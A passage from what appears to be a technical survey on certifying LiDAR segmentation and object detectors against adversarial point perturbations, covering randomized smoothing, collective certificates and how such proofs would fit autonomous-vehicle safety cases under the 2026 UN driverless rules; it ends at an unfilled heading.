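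The paper's theorem states that the model's output at the labelled points stays the same, but the proof only shows that the majority label does. Suppose 76% of the votes at a point are for "pedestrian". A perturbation of size R can reduce this to 51%, which is still a majority but is below the 75% threshold, so the model would abstain. An attacker therefore can't change a certified label from "pedestrian" to "road", but may be able to remove it. Ruling out abstention for the same R would require about 91% of the votes on the original cloud. Alternatively, a vehicle could always use the majority label and apply the threshold only when computing certificates.

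### Testing thousands of points at once

Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. At 0.1% per point, a cloud of 2,048 points could contain about two false certificates on average. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false certificate below α by testing each of the N points at level α/N.

SegCertify normally uses the Holm correction, which is slightly less conservative than Bonferroni. It sorts the points from the strongest evidence to the weakest and tests them at levels α/N, α/(N − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. Fischer and colleagues found that using Bonferroni instead lowered certified accuracy on point clouds by at most 0.43 percentage points.

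The correction also requires few extra noisy copies for points on which all the copies agree. If a label's true vote share were only τ, the chance that all n copies would vote for it would be τⁿ. The table shows how many copies are needed to push this chance below α/N, with α = 0.001.

| Points in the cloud | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 135 | 688 |
| 2,048 | 51 | 284 | 1,446 |
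| 34,000 | 61 | 339 | 1,726 |

Certifying a full nuScenes sweep takes only about 2.5 times as many copies as certifying one point. Points with closer votes need many more copies, and the model abstains on them if there are too few.

### SegCertify's results on point clouds

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 ShapeNet objects of 2,048 points, each scaled so that its farthest point was at distance 1 from the centre. They used a version of PointNet++ trained with noise of σ = 0.25. Some models also received the surface normal (the direction perpendicular to the surface) at each point. Certified accuracy is the share of all points that are both correctly labelled and certified.

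| Threshold τ | Radius R | Certified accuracy, coordinates only | Abstentions | Certified accuracy, with normals | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 62% | 32% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.85 | 0.26 | 52% | 44% | 71% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 41% | 56% | 62% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 20% | 78% | 39% | 60% |

Without smoothing, the same networks labelled 81% of points correctly from coordinates alone and 86% with normals. Networks trained without noise reached about 90%.

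For a car-sized object, a radius of 0.17 would let an attacker move one point by about 43 cm or all 2,048 points by about 9 mm each.

The results with normals are too optimistic for LiDAR. The noise changed only the coordinates, so the certificate covers only attacks that leave the normals unchanged. A LiDAR doesn't measure normals directly, and if software estimates them from nearby points, moving those points would change the normals too.

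SegCertify did better on images. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs, it certified 88% of pixels at the same radius of 0.17, close to the network's ordinary accuracy of 91%. It also needed only 100 noisy copies, compared with at least 1,000 for point clouds. Fischer and colleagues attribute the gap to noise moving the points in a point cloud, whereas in an image it changes only a pixel's colour. A point can move from the seat of a chair to a leg, where a different label is correct, so the votes at that point vary even if the network makes no mistakes.

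Fischer and colleagues also applied SegCertify to rotations about all three axes. It certified 69% of points for a combined angle of about 5° and 61% for about 10°, while the network's ordinary accuracy was 77%. The proof requires that the angles of successive rotations add, which is true for rotations about a single axis but not about three, so these figures are approximations, not strict certificates.

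Certifying one object took 54 seconds with 1,000 noisy copies and over eight minutes with 10,000. Chu and colleagues also used smoothing to certify part segmentation, but their methods were designed for particular transformations.

### Falling back to a coarser label

The model often abstains because it cannot distinguish between similar classes, such as car and truck. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, certify a broader label in such cases. Their hierarchy for street images places "bus" under "vehicle", and "vehicle" under "dynamic obstacle".

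The method first runs the model on a few noisy copies of the input and averages the class probabilities at each pixel. It tries to certify a coarser label where the gap between the top two classes is smaller. It then tests that label on new noisy copies, so the choice of label does not bias the test.

This lowered the share of abstentions from 7% to 5% on Cityscapes. On ACDC, which contains driving images taken in snow, rain, fog and darkness, it fell from 21% to 16%. To account for the lost detail, Anani and colleagues give less credit for broader labels. With 19 classes, a correct label that covers four of them earns

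1 − log 4 / log 19 = 0.53

instead of 1. Even by this measure, the method scored slightly higher than SegCertify on both datasets.

They tested only images, but the idea should carry over to LiDAR because it changes only how the votes are counted. The hierarchy would need to suit the task. On Cityscapes, one common confusion was between buildings and people, which the hierarchy groups as obstacles. That label is enough for a car to avoid driving there, but not to predict whether the obstacle will step into the road. If the model cannot distinguish "road" from "low obstacle", no broader label is useful.

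### Proving surface normals on small patches

*Assured Point Cloud Perception* (Serrano, Nogin and Warren, 2023) uses networks to estimate the surface normal from a small patch of points, which is a smaller problem than labelling a scene. Normals help to distinguish roads from walls, because a road's normal points up and a wall's points sideways.

The correct normal follows from the shape of the surface, so a proof can show that the predicted normal is correct, not just stable. The proofs in *Assured Point Cloud Perception* cover whole continuous sets of patches instead of small changes to individual test examples. To help with this, the paper uses networks small enough for existing verification tools and a patch representation that does not depend on point density. This is valuable for LiDAR, where density falls with distance.

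The researchers trained a model only in simulation and used it without further training on several real systems, including a US Army autonomous vehicle. This is encouraging experimental evidence, but the proofs cover only the sets of patches the researchers specified. A complete system would also need information besides normals to separate the flat roof of a car from the road beneath it, because both have normals that point up.

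### From the parts of a chair to a street

Part segmentation is much easier than labelling a street scene. In Fischer and colleagues' test, the network received the object's category as an input, so for a chair it only had to choose between a few parts. A street model has to choose between all its classes at every point, and for nuScenes there are 16.

ShapeNet objects are also complete and evenly sampled, unlike objects in a LiDAR scan of a street. A chair leg may have 100 points, while a distant pedestrian may have five.

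Scale causes a further problem. The researchers scaled every ShapeNet object to the same size, so the noise was always in proportion to the object. In a street, the same noise applies to both lorries and kerbs. If a pavement is 12 cm higher than the road, noise of 0.25 m moves about 40% of road points closer to the pavement's height than to the road's. The network can still average over many points, but the votes near the kerb are likely to be split.

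Less noise would keep these classes distinguishable, but even noise of 0.25 m is too weak to certify a whole sweep against shifts of 1 cm.

### What exists for road scenes

No published certificate appears to cover point labels on SemanticKITTI or nuScenes, or segmentation of range images, which arrange a sweep's points by the direction of the laser beam. The closest result is *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which certifies a model for the simpler task of separating road from everything else in a camera image. The model also uses a depth image from a LiDAR and is tested on KITTI Road.

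MMCert is a voting method like PointGuard. For each vote, it randomly keeps 9,000 of the camera image's 465,750 pixels and 1,000 of the depth image's. The model labels every pixel from this reduced input, and each pixel's final label is the majority of 100 votes. The certificate covers attacks that change a limited number of pixels in each image in any way. Wang and colleagues use SegCertify's approach to abstentions and the Holm correction. Their certified IoU counts every pixel without a certificate as an error, so it is a lower bound on the IoU under attack.

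MMCert outperformed an earlier voting method, which samples both images together, for every combination of budgets tested. But the budgets are small. With these settings, the formula allows at most about 17 changed pixels in each image, even where all 100 votes agree, or about 170 if the attacker changes only the depth image.

A changed pixel also differs from a changed LiDAR point. The depth image has about four times as many pixels as a KITTI sweep has points. If software fills the gaps between laser returns, one false return could change many pixels. MMCert certifies camera pixels against changed depth values, so it falls short of certifying LiDAR points against changed LiDAR points.

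Research on ordinary images is further ahead. *Robustness verification of semantic segmentation neural networks using relaxed reachability* (2021) introduced deterministic proofs for image segmentation and measured the percentage of pixels proved robust, but its test images included simple scenes of handwritten digits. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) handles street images by estimating a single region that contains the outputs for all pixels, which avoids a separate statistical test for each pixel. Like the sampling method for YOLO, it gives a guarantee for random perturbations but not for the worst case.

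Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid sampling altogether. They build networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the outputs can change with the input. If the gap between the top two scores at a correctly labelled pixel is m, its label is safe for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

m / (√2 L).

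One run of the network computes this for every pixel. Certifying a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel street image takes less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than smoothing. The method would not work directly for voxel or pillar networks, because their features jump when a point crosses a cell border, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists for changes in the point coordinates.

Range images may be a better starting point. *Invascal* (2026) describes each pixel as corresponding almost exactly to one laser beam. An error in the measured distance changes the pixel's value but not its position, so the methods for photographs could apply with few changes. Such a certificate would not cover a rotated sensor mount, which moves objects to other pixels. *Invascal* estimates how uncertain each label is, which can be useful for driving but does not guarantee that a label will stay the same when the input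 changes.

### Which points go without a certificate

The average share of certified points can hide the failures that matter most. A pedestrian with 20 points makes up 0.06% of an average nuScenes sweep. A model could have a certified accuracy of 99.9% even if no point on that person is certified.

Results from images suggest that abstentions do concentrate in the wrong places. On Cityscapes, Anani and colleagues found that SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of pixels at class boundaries and 5.1% elsewhere. Its abstention rate was 7% over all pixels but 21% when every class counted equally, so it abstained more often on rare classes. Coarser labels reduced these two rates to 5% and 16%, leaving much the same imbalance.

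The problem is probably worse for point clouds, since noise can move points off a narrow object. The table shows how often a point stays within the object's width under noise of 0.25 m, assuming points are evenly spread across that width and considering only sideways movement.

| Object | Width | Points still within the width |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 0.2 m | 30% |
| Pedestrian | 0.5 m | 61% |
| Car from behind | 1.8 m | 89% |

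A network may still recognise a stray point if the pole stands in the open. If the pole is next to a hedge, the vote for "pole" is unlikely to reach even the lowest threshold, 75%. Distance makes this worse because the network has fewer neighbouring points to use.

A useful evaluation would therefore report certified accuracy by class, distance and object size. It could also count objects instead of points, because a vehicle can avoid hitting a person without labeling every point on them correctly. For example, it could report the share of pedestrians with at least five points certified as some kind of obstacle.

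The software also has to decide what to do with points that have no label. For Autoware's ground filter, which removes drivable surface, the safe choice is to keep any point on which the model abstains, but this can produce false obstacles. On an empty road, if the model abstains on 5% of 10,000 road points, the filter would pass on 500 points as possible obstacles.

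## Certifying many point labels against one attacker

Counting individually certified points understates how much of a sweep is safe. Each certificate assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget against that one point, but a real attacker has to attack every point with the same changed sweep, so budget used on one side of the street is not available for the other.

Suppose a scene has 40 regions that do not influence one another. Changing any label in a region takes at least four altered points there, and the attacker can alter ten in total. Separate certificates cover none of the regions, because the attacker could use all ten points on any one of them. But changing labels in three regions would take at least 12 points, so the attacker can affect at most two, and at least 38 regions keep all their labels.

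A proof of this kind, called a collective certificate, gives the number of safe regions but doesn't identify them, so it offers no extra guarantee for a particular pedestrian. In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) note that with a single target, the problem reduces to ordinary certification.

The example also assumes that altered points stay in their region. A point that moves from one region to another changes both, so ten moved points make 20 changes. That is enough to attack five regions, which lowers the guarantee to 35.

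### The attacker's budget as an optimization problem

Real regions overlap and differ in robustness, so the worst case takes more than a division. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, a paper first presented in 2021, compute it by solving the attacker's problem. Let T be the set of labels to protect and r the total budget. For each label n, let p_n be the smallest number of changes that its own certificate does not cover. Let ψ_mn be 1 if location m is in the label's receptive field, the part of the input that can influence it, and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses the number of changes b_m at each location, and t_n is 1 if label n might change. The number of labels that are certain to survive is the minimum of

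|T| − Σ_n t_n

subject to

Σ_m ψ_mn b_m ≥ p_n t_n for every n, and Σ_m b_m ≤ r.

The first constraint counts a label as changed only if the attacker makes at least p_n changes inside that label's receptive field, since changes elsewhere cannot affect it. The second limits the attacker to a single budget of changes across all labels. The method works with any base certificate, which is a proof about a single label that supplies p_n.

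The b_m must be whole numbers and each t_n must be 0 or 1, which makes large problems slow to solve. The researchers therefore allow fractions, which turns the problem into a linear program. This gives the attacker more options, so the guarantee may weaken but remains sound. In the example, the attacker can now change 10/4 = 2.5 regions, which leaves 37.5. The true number is whole, so it can be rounded up and the guarantee is still 38.

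The relaxation loosens the bound more when the program counts labels. If each region has 850 points, the attacker can change at most 1,700 of the 34,000 labels under the exact program and 2,125 under the relaxed one.

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method on graph neural networks, which label each item in a network from its own attributes and those of its neighbours. On Citeseer, a citation network with 2,110 items, the method raised the average number of deleted attributes that a certificate covered from 7 to 352. The gain was this large because each item's label depended only on items within two links. Each certificate took 0.29 seconds to compute.

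The program can also include limits on where the attacker can act. Limiting the attacker to at most one deleted link per item more than doubled the certified share for a total budget of 1,000 deletions. A similar limit could describe a roadside attacker who can disturb laser returns from only one direction.

Later papers apply the idea to attackers who tamper with training data. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) covers false training labels, and *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) covers poisoned examples.

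### Localized randomized smoothing

Many segmentation networks let every pixel influence every label, though nearby pixels usually matter most. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the image into a grid and smooths each cell's labels separately, with little noise in and around that cell and more noise farther away. The labels stay accurate because the most relevant pixels get little noise, and the stronger noise farther away makes the labels robust to changes there.

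Let s_d be the standard deviation of the noise on input value d, and q_n the share of noisy copies that vote for label n. The label is safe for every changed input x′ such that

Σ_d (x′_d − x_d)² / s_d² < (Φ⁻¹(q_n))².

A change therefore counts for less where the noise is stronger. A program like the earlier one takes these base certificates and divides the total squared change among the parts of the image.

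Suppose an image has two halves, and every label wins 97.7% of the votes, which makes the right-hand side 4. The labels in each half are predicted with noise of 0.1 in that half and 0.5 in the other. A change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.2 is enough to attack either half, but attacking both takes 0.28. At least one half is therefore safe from an attacker with a budget of 0.25. Ordinary smoothing with noise of 0.1 and the same votes would certify neither half against this attacker, because its certificates don't account for where a change occurs.

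The main experiment used 100 everyday photographs from the Pascal-VOC dataset, a U-Net segmentation network and a grid of 15 cells. With noise between 0.15 and 1.0, separate certificates reached a radius of at most 0.45, while the linear program extended this to 1.15. In another comparison, localized smoothing increased the average certified radius from 0.24 to 0.25 and raised the mean IoU over all classes by 6.1 percentage points.

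But each cell needs its own noisy copies. The next table shows where localized smoothing gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness than SegCertify, which uses the same noise everywhere.

| Network and dataset | Total copies compared with SegCertify | Better at a mean IoU of |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, Pascal-VOC | 15 times as many | Above 35.3% |
| U-Net, Pascal-VOC | Same number | 52.4–57.8% and above 60.8% |
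| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 24 times as many | Up to 21% |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | Same number | Up to 11% |

With equal computation, most of the advantage on Pascal-VOC disappears. On the street images of Cityscapes, the method helps only networks that are too inaccurate to be useful. This may be because DeepLabv3 spaces out its convolutions to take in more context, so its labels depend less on nearby pixels. The researchers also did not train this network with the localized noise.

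Sampling takes far longer than solving the linear program. Running the 153,600 copies for one image took 70 seconds with U-Net and 20 minutes with DeepLabv3, while solving the program took less than three seconds. Qu and colleagues measured 0.16 seconds per run for LiDAR detectors. At that speed, the same number of copies would take almost seven hours per sweep.

### Joint certificates without locality

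Massena and colleagues obtain a joint guarantee from the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. This constant limits the combined change in all the scores, so the attacker has to divide that change among the pixels. If R_i is the certified radius of label i on its own, an attacker with budget ε can change a set of labels only if the sum of their R_i² is at most ε². Adding up the R_i², starting with the least robust label, until the sum would exceed ε² gives the worst case.

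If every label has a radius of 0.05 and the attacker's budget is 0.1, separate certificates guarantee none of the labels. The joint certificate guarantees that at most four labels can change, however large the image is.

On Cityscapes, the Lipschitz method certified 81.8% of pixels as correct at a radius of 0.1. SegCertify certified 83.1% but was much slower, running the network 80 times per image. The Lipschitz method would suit LiDAR range images but not voxel networks. Massena and colleagues also excluded standard attention layers, because those layers are not Lipschitz-continuous.

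Rotations allow another kind of joint certificate, although nobody appears to have published one for point clouds. Suppose a verifier such as 3DCertify divides a range of ±10° into four 5° pieces and fails to certify a different 1% of labels in each piece. Only 96% of labels are certified for the whole range, but at least 99% are safe at any single angle, and a sensor mount can have only one angle at a time. This guarantee comes from counting the certified labels in each piece and taking the lowest count, so it requires neither locality nor extra runs of the verifier.

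### How far a LiDAR segmenter looks

No published collective certificate appears to cover point clouds, so any estimate for LiDAR must be extrapolated from graphs and images. The most important quantity is the width of the receptive field.

*LargeKernel3D* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the layout of MinkowskiNet, a widely used sparse-convolution segmenter. The initial layer has a kernel 5 voxels wide. Four stages then each halve the resolution, and four more restore it. The table assumes that each stage has four convolutions of width 3 and that each halving step combines pairs of cells. A convolution of width 3 widens the receptive field by two cells, and each cell is 16 voxels wide at a sixteenth of the original resolution.

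| Layers | Voxels added to the width |
|---|---|
| Initial layer | 5 |
| Four halving steps | 15 |
| 4 convolutions at full resolution | 8 |
| 8 at half resolution | 32 |
| 8 at a quarter | 64 |
| 8 at an eighth | 128 |
| 4 at a sixteenth | 128 |
| **Total** | **380** |

With 5 cm voxels, the receptive field is 19 m wide, so an altered point can influence labels up to about 9.5 m away in each direction. A sweep with a range of 70 m covers about 15,400 m², or 43 patches of this size. The example with 40 regions is therefore realistic in scale, but neighbouring patches are not independent. If changing a label takes four altered points and the budget is ten, the labels at risk cover at most the area of 2.5 patches, or 6% of the scene.

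In practice, networks use less context than this. Chen and colleagues found that the region that noticeably influences an ordinary sparse detector's output "hardly covers a nearby car". Localized smoothing could benefit from that, but a strict proof has to use the full 19 m.

Newer networks are designed to have larger receptive fields. If the convolutions in the table were 7 voxels wide instead of 3, the receptive field would grow to 1,100 voxels, or 55 m. *LSK3DNet* (2024) uses kernels larger than 9 by 9 by 9 voxels for LiDAR segmentation. The detector in *GeoPillars* (2026) has kernels up to 13 cells wide, and its layers together have a receptive field 201 cells wide on a grid 256 cells wide. At most four outputs on that grid can have receptive fields that don't overlap.

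Attention can directly connect points that are far apart. *A Preprocessing and Postprocessing Voxel-based Method for LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Improvement* (2024) describes SphereFormer, which groups points into windows that extend outwards from the sensor. Sparse points far from the sensor can then use information from dense points near it. This improves the distant points' labels but also lets an attacker influence those labels from close to the vehicle.

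Global pooling, such as PointNet's maximum over the whole cloud, lets every point influence every label. This leaves no locality to exploit, so the program of Schuchardt and colleagues gives the same answer as separate certificates. Fischer and colleagues raised this objection in 2021, noting that modern segmentation models commonly use global information.

### Added points and uneven density

Added points are harder to handle than deletions because they can activate empty cells. Sun, Qing and colleagues (2024) report in *An Empirical Study of Training State-of-the-Art LiDAR Segmentation Models* that often less than 1% of the voxels in a LiDAR sample contain any points. Gaps between objects can stop information from spreading through a sparse network, and a few added points could bridge those gaps.

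This problem is more serious for graphs, because an attacker who can add links can connect any two items. Every item may then belong to every receptive field, so the certificate by Schuchardt and colleagues no longer helps. Lai and colleagues solved this for attackers who add items with a limited number of links each. When the attacker could add 5% more items to Citeseer, their collective certificate covered 81.2% of labels, while separate certificates covered none.

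LiDAR grids should be easier to certify because an added point can't change the distance between two voxels. The 380-voxel limit holds whichever cells are active, as long as the proof doesn't rely on empty cells to block information. The limit would fail if an attacker could add enough points to reach a cap on the total number of voxels or pillars, because points added at one end of the street could then make the software discard points at the other.

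Uneven point density also weakens the guarantee. Suppose that, from 2 to 70 m, the number of points per square metre falls with the square of the distance. The 19 m patch around the vehicle then contains about 47% of all points, and a patch next to it another 5%. Eight well-placed changes could put about half of all labels at risk, although the two patches cover less than 5% of the area.

Grid cells that grow with distance would spread the points more evenly. For this reason, *CASSPR* (2022), which recognises places from LiDAR scans, uses cells whose volume grows with the square of the distance. A fixed number of such cells would cover a small area near the car and a large one far away.

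Distant objects also take fewer changes to attack. Suppose a scene has five nearby regions that take 20 changes each to attack and 35 distant ones that take one each. With ten changes, the attacker can alter labels in ten distant regions, a quarter of the regions in the scene. If each of these ten contains 20 points, only 200 of the scene's 34,000 labels are at risk, so 99.4% of points are still certified.

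### Where the base certificates could come from

The optimization also needs a certificate for each label, and none exists yet for street segmentation when an attacker can add or delete points. PointCert, the voting method from Zhang and colleagues, could be adapted. It puts each point in only one sub-cloud, but a segmentation version would have to insert the point being labelled into every sub-cloud so that every sub-cloud yields a vote on its label.

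If each certificate covers 25 deletions, as in the earlier PointCert example, changing a label takes at least 26. Separate certificates therefore guarantee no labels against an attacker who can delete 170 points from a sweep. A collective certificate would show that this attacker can change labels in at most six regions that don't influence one another. This adaptation is untested, and the segmenter would have to work with very sparse sub-clouds.

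*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) offers another defense against attackers who move a limited number of points. The method adds noise to a random subset of the input and has worked on images and graphs. A certificate is possible only if the noise has more than a 50% chance of reaching all the altered points. If each point receives noise with probability 0.9, the certificate can cover at most six altered points, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48.

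Localized smoothing seems attractive for LiDAR because weak noise near a kerb would keep the kerb visible. Its formula requires the same noise levels for the original and the changed input. Images meet this requirement because each pixel stays in its grid cell, but an attacker could move a LiDAR point into a cell with a different noise level, and the formula would no longer apply. Setting the noise by laser beam would avoid this problem if the attack changes only the measured distances, because each point would keep its beam.

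### How many boxes one attacker can remove

The same optimization could bound how many objects disappear from a detector's output, but no published certificate appears to do this. Schuchardt and colleagues note that Chiang and colleagues' median smoothing treats each detected object independently.

For each object, p_n would be the smallest number of altered points for which a matching box is no longer guaranteed in the final list. The receptive field would have to account for every step after the network. Peak picking adds only the neighbouring cells, but non-maximum suppression can extend the field much farther, because whether one box is deleted can depend on whether a neighbouring box was deleted first, and this dependence may continue along a row of parked cars.

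Suppose 20 vehicles stand in five groups of four, with the groups too far apart to influence one another. Removing a vehicle's box takes six altered points anywhere in its receptive field, and the attacker can alter at most ten. Separate certificates protect no vehicles. The attacker has enough points to attack only one group, so a collective certificate guarantees that at least 16 vehicles remain detected. The relaxed program guarantees only 14.

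If all 20 vehicles are close together, the same six altered points could count against each one, reducing the guarantee to zero. This could happen in ordinary city traffic with PointPillars, whose receptive field is about 23.5 m wide.

Weighted base certificates, such as those from localized smoothing, would help here. Suppose a change to a vehicle's own points counts as one towards the six needed to remove it, but a change elsewhere counts as only a tenth. Each change then adds at most 1.1 to the combined total for any two vehicles, so ten changes add at most 11. Removing both would take 12, so at most one vehicle can disappear, and the guarantee rises from zero vehicles to 19.

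That vehicle could still be the one directly ahead. Counting only objects in the critical area would make the result more relevant, and the program could also weight a pedestrian in the ego vehicle's path more heavily than a parked car.

Invented boxes are much harder to limit, because every empty position on the output map could produce one. If these positions are 0.64 m apart, a patch 23.5 m wide contains about 1,350 of them. Even if no two neighbouring positions can both be peaks, more than 300 could produce a box. The certificate therefore cannot rule out hundreds of false objects when an attacker can add enough points to affect one patch, although a real detector would probably report far fewer.

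## What a safety case for an autonomous vehicle would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. It connects a guarantee about a detector's output, such as that at most one vehicle can vanish from its list of boxes, to the regulator's much broader decision about whether a car may drive itself on public roads.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

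A safety case splits one broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. *TIGARS Overview and Introduction to the TIGARS Topic Notes* (2020), from a British and Japanese project on autonomous vehicles, uses a common framework of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence can be a test result, a proof or a record of how engineers built the system. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and under what assumptions.

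Perception sits several levels below the top claim. For a robotaxi, one branch might look like this:

- The vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its manufacturer designed it for.
- It does not hit pedestrians who step into the road.
- Its perception system reports every pedestrian within 30 m early and accurately enough for the planner.
- Its LiDAR detector still finds a pedestrian after any five of that person's points disappear.

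A certificate could prove the claim about missing points, at least for particular sweeps. The claim about the whole perception system also needs evidence about cameras, radar and tracking, and the claim about collisions needs evidence about the planner and the brakes. Most of these steps are inductive, meaning the evidence makes a claim more likely without proving it.

The top claim also depends on how much harm an error could do. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Waymo's account of its approach, sorts acceptance criteria for driving behaviour along five dimensions, including the potential severity of harm and the vehicle's role in a conflict. Certified accuracy does not account for these dimensions, so a parked car behind the vehicle counts as much as a child in front of it.

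### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards voted for the first international rules on fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two instruments with much the same technical content. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation, now GTR No. 26, is a non-binding template that countries such as the United States and China can turn into national law, while Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it. Those will probably include EU members, Japan and South Korea. Their authorities approve a vehicle before its sale and recognise each other's approvals.

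Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News) had given an estimate of about a month.

Both instruments require the manufacturer to submit a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence, showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or another assessor then reviews the safety case. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles in service.

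The rules are much less specific about perception. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the January draft of the GTR, which requires the system to detect and respond to objects and events relevant to driving. The draft sets no numerical performance limits and requires no particular technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

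Sidley, Inside Global Tech and UN News list simulation, track tests and real-world tests as validation methods, but not formal proof. A manufacturer could presumably include a certificate as extra evidence, but would still have to do the testing. A June amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the limitations of each simulation toolchain, so proofs that rely on simulated data may also face questions.

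The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, supports the GTR but complains that the draft doesn't define how many scenarios are "sufficient" or how to measure the human benchmark. The draft also requires an independent review of the safety case without specifying the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. Qualifications would matter a great deal for certificates, because a reviewer would have to notice mistakes such as the wrong bounds in the last layer of Cheng's code or the misused confidence level in *COMMIT*'s pseudocode.

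More detail is coming in a guidance document dated 13 November 2026, which covers the structure of the safety case, and in further work on how to generate evidence for it (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The United States is also updating its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases.

### Standards and published safety cases for perception

Three standards help fill in what the UN rules leave open. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working detector fails to recognise a person in an unusual costume. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) gives guidance on the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including their data and training. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, but sets no pass-or-fail tests for driving. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026)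 describes ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262, which covers hardware and software faults, as insufficient by themselves for highly automated vehicles.

Published safety cases for perception are rare, and their robustness evidence comes mostly from tests. *The Missing Link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2022) argues that many proposals contain a safety case for the vehicle and another for the neural network, but no argument that connects them. It provides a template for that argument, which traces the vehicle's safety requirements down to performance requirements for the perception component. A robustness certificate for a detector also lacks an argument connecting it to the vehicle's safety requirements.

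AMLAS is a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. Developers using it derive requirements for both performance and robustness from the needs of the whole system. They can use formal verification as well as tests, but they must justify that the property they prove adequately represents the safety requirement.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, and published the complete safety case for its camera-based detector. Under the robustness requirements, the detector must perform adequately whatever a pedestrian's pose, size or appearance, and the team tested this on simulated images. This robustness differs from resistance to small changes in one image and is closer to what a driver would care about.

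Cheng's paper on PIXOR sketches an argument that includes proofs. The main claim is that the detector misses no vehicle in the critical area. Cheng supports this claim with the loss function, robust training and box merging described earlier, but calls this list of measures partial.

To get from a certified detector to "no unreasonable risk", a safety case would have to show all of the following:

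- The perturbation set covers the disturbances that occur on the road.
- The detector is right about the undisturbed scene.
- The guaranteed box error fits within the planner's buffer.
- Results on test sweeps carry over to new roads.
- The certified detector runs in time.
- The vehicle can handle errors over successive sweeps.

### Disturbances on real roads

Suppose a certificate covers every sweep in which each point moves by up to 1 cm. That limit is smaller than the nuScenes LiDAR's ordinary measurement error of about 2 cm. It is also tiny compared with the shifts that mounting errors cause, because turning the sensor by just over 0.01° moves a point 50 m away by 1 cm.

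The vehicle's own movement causes another error. At 10 sweeps a second, a car driving at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m during each sweep, so the software has to correct the position of every point. If its speed estimate is off by 1%, some points end up 1.4 cm from where they should be.

A manufacturer could choose a larger set after measuring real disturbances. Measuring is easiest with a parked vehicle, which can record the same street in dry weather and in rain. If the changes stay within the set in 300 independent rain showers, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of similar showers would exceed it. The number of showers matters more than the number of sweeps, because the 36,000 sweeps recorded in an hour of rain mostly repeat the same test.

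Some hazards, such as an overturned lorry, change a sweep of an ordinary street by more than any realistic budget of shifted or deleted points allows. Certificates for such budgets don't cover these hazards, so the safety case would need other evidence that the detector recognises them.

### Correct boxes and the planner's buffer

A certificate for a labelled sweep can include correctness. If a detector finds 98% of the vehicles in the critical area on undisturbed test sweeps, and a method certifies 90% of those detections, the guarantee covers 88.2% of the vehicles.

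A car on the road has no ground-truth labels, so it could only certify that bounded changes to the input wouldn't change the detector's output. That doesn't help if the detector misses a pedestrian from the start. A more robust LiDAR detector would not reveal the mistake, though another sensor might.

The box guarantee also has to suit the planner. Cheng assumes a planner that relies entirely on the detector and keeps a fixed buffer around each box. If part of a real object extends beyond that buffer, the car can hit it on a path the planner treats as clear.

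Suppose the buffer is 0.5 m on each side. In the earlier example for Cheng's containment lemma, a heading error of up to 10° required 0.55 m, which exceeds the buffer, while an error of up to 2° required 0.24 m. The data are also out of date by the time the planner uses them. If the sweep and the processing each take 0.1 seconds, a car moving sideways at 1 m/s during a lane change travels another 0.2 m. With the 2° limit, that leaves only 0.06 m for steering errors and errors in the vehicle's own position.

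A detector certificate would have no obvious place in the safety case for an end-to-end system, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions and may not output any boxes to certify. The proof would have to cover the driving decision itself, which is even harder to specify than a box. Japan has proposed that the UN group consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements.

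### From test sweeps to new roads

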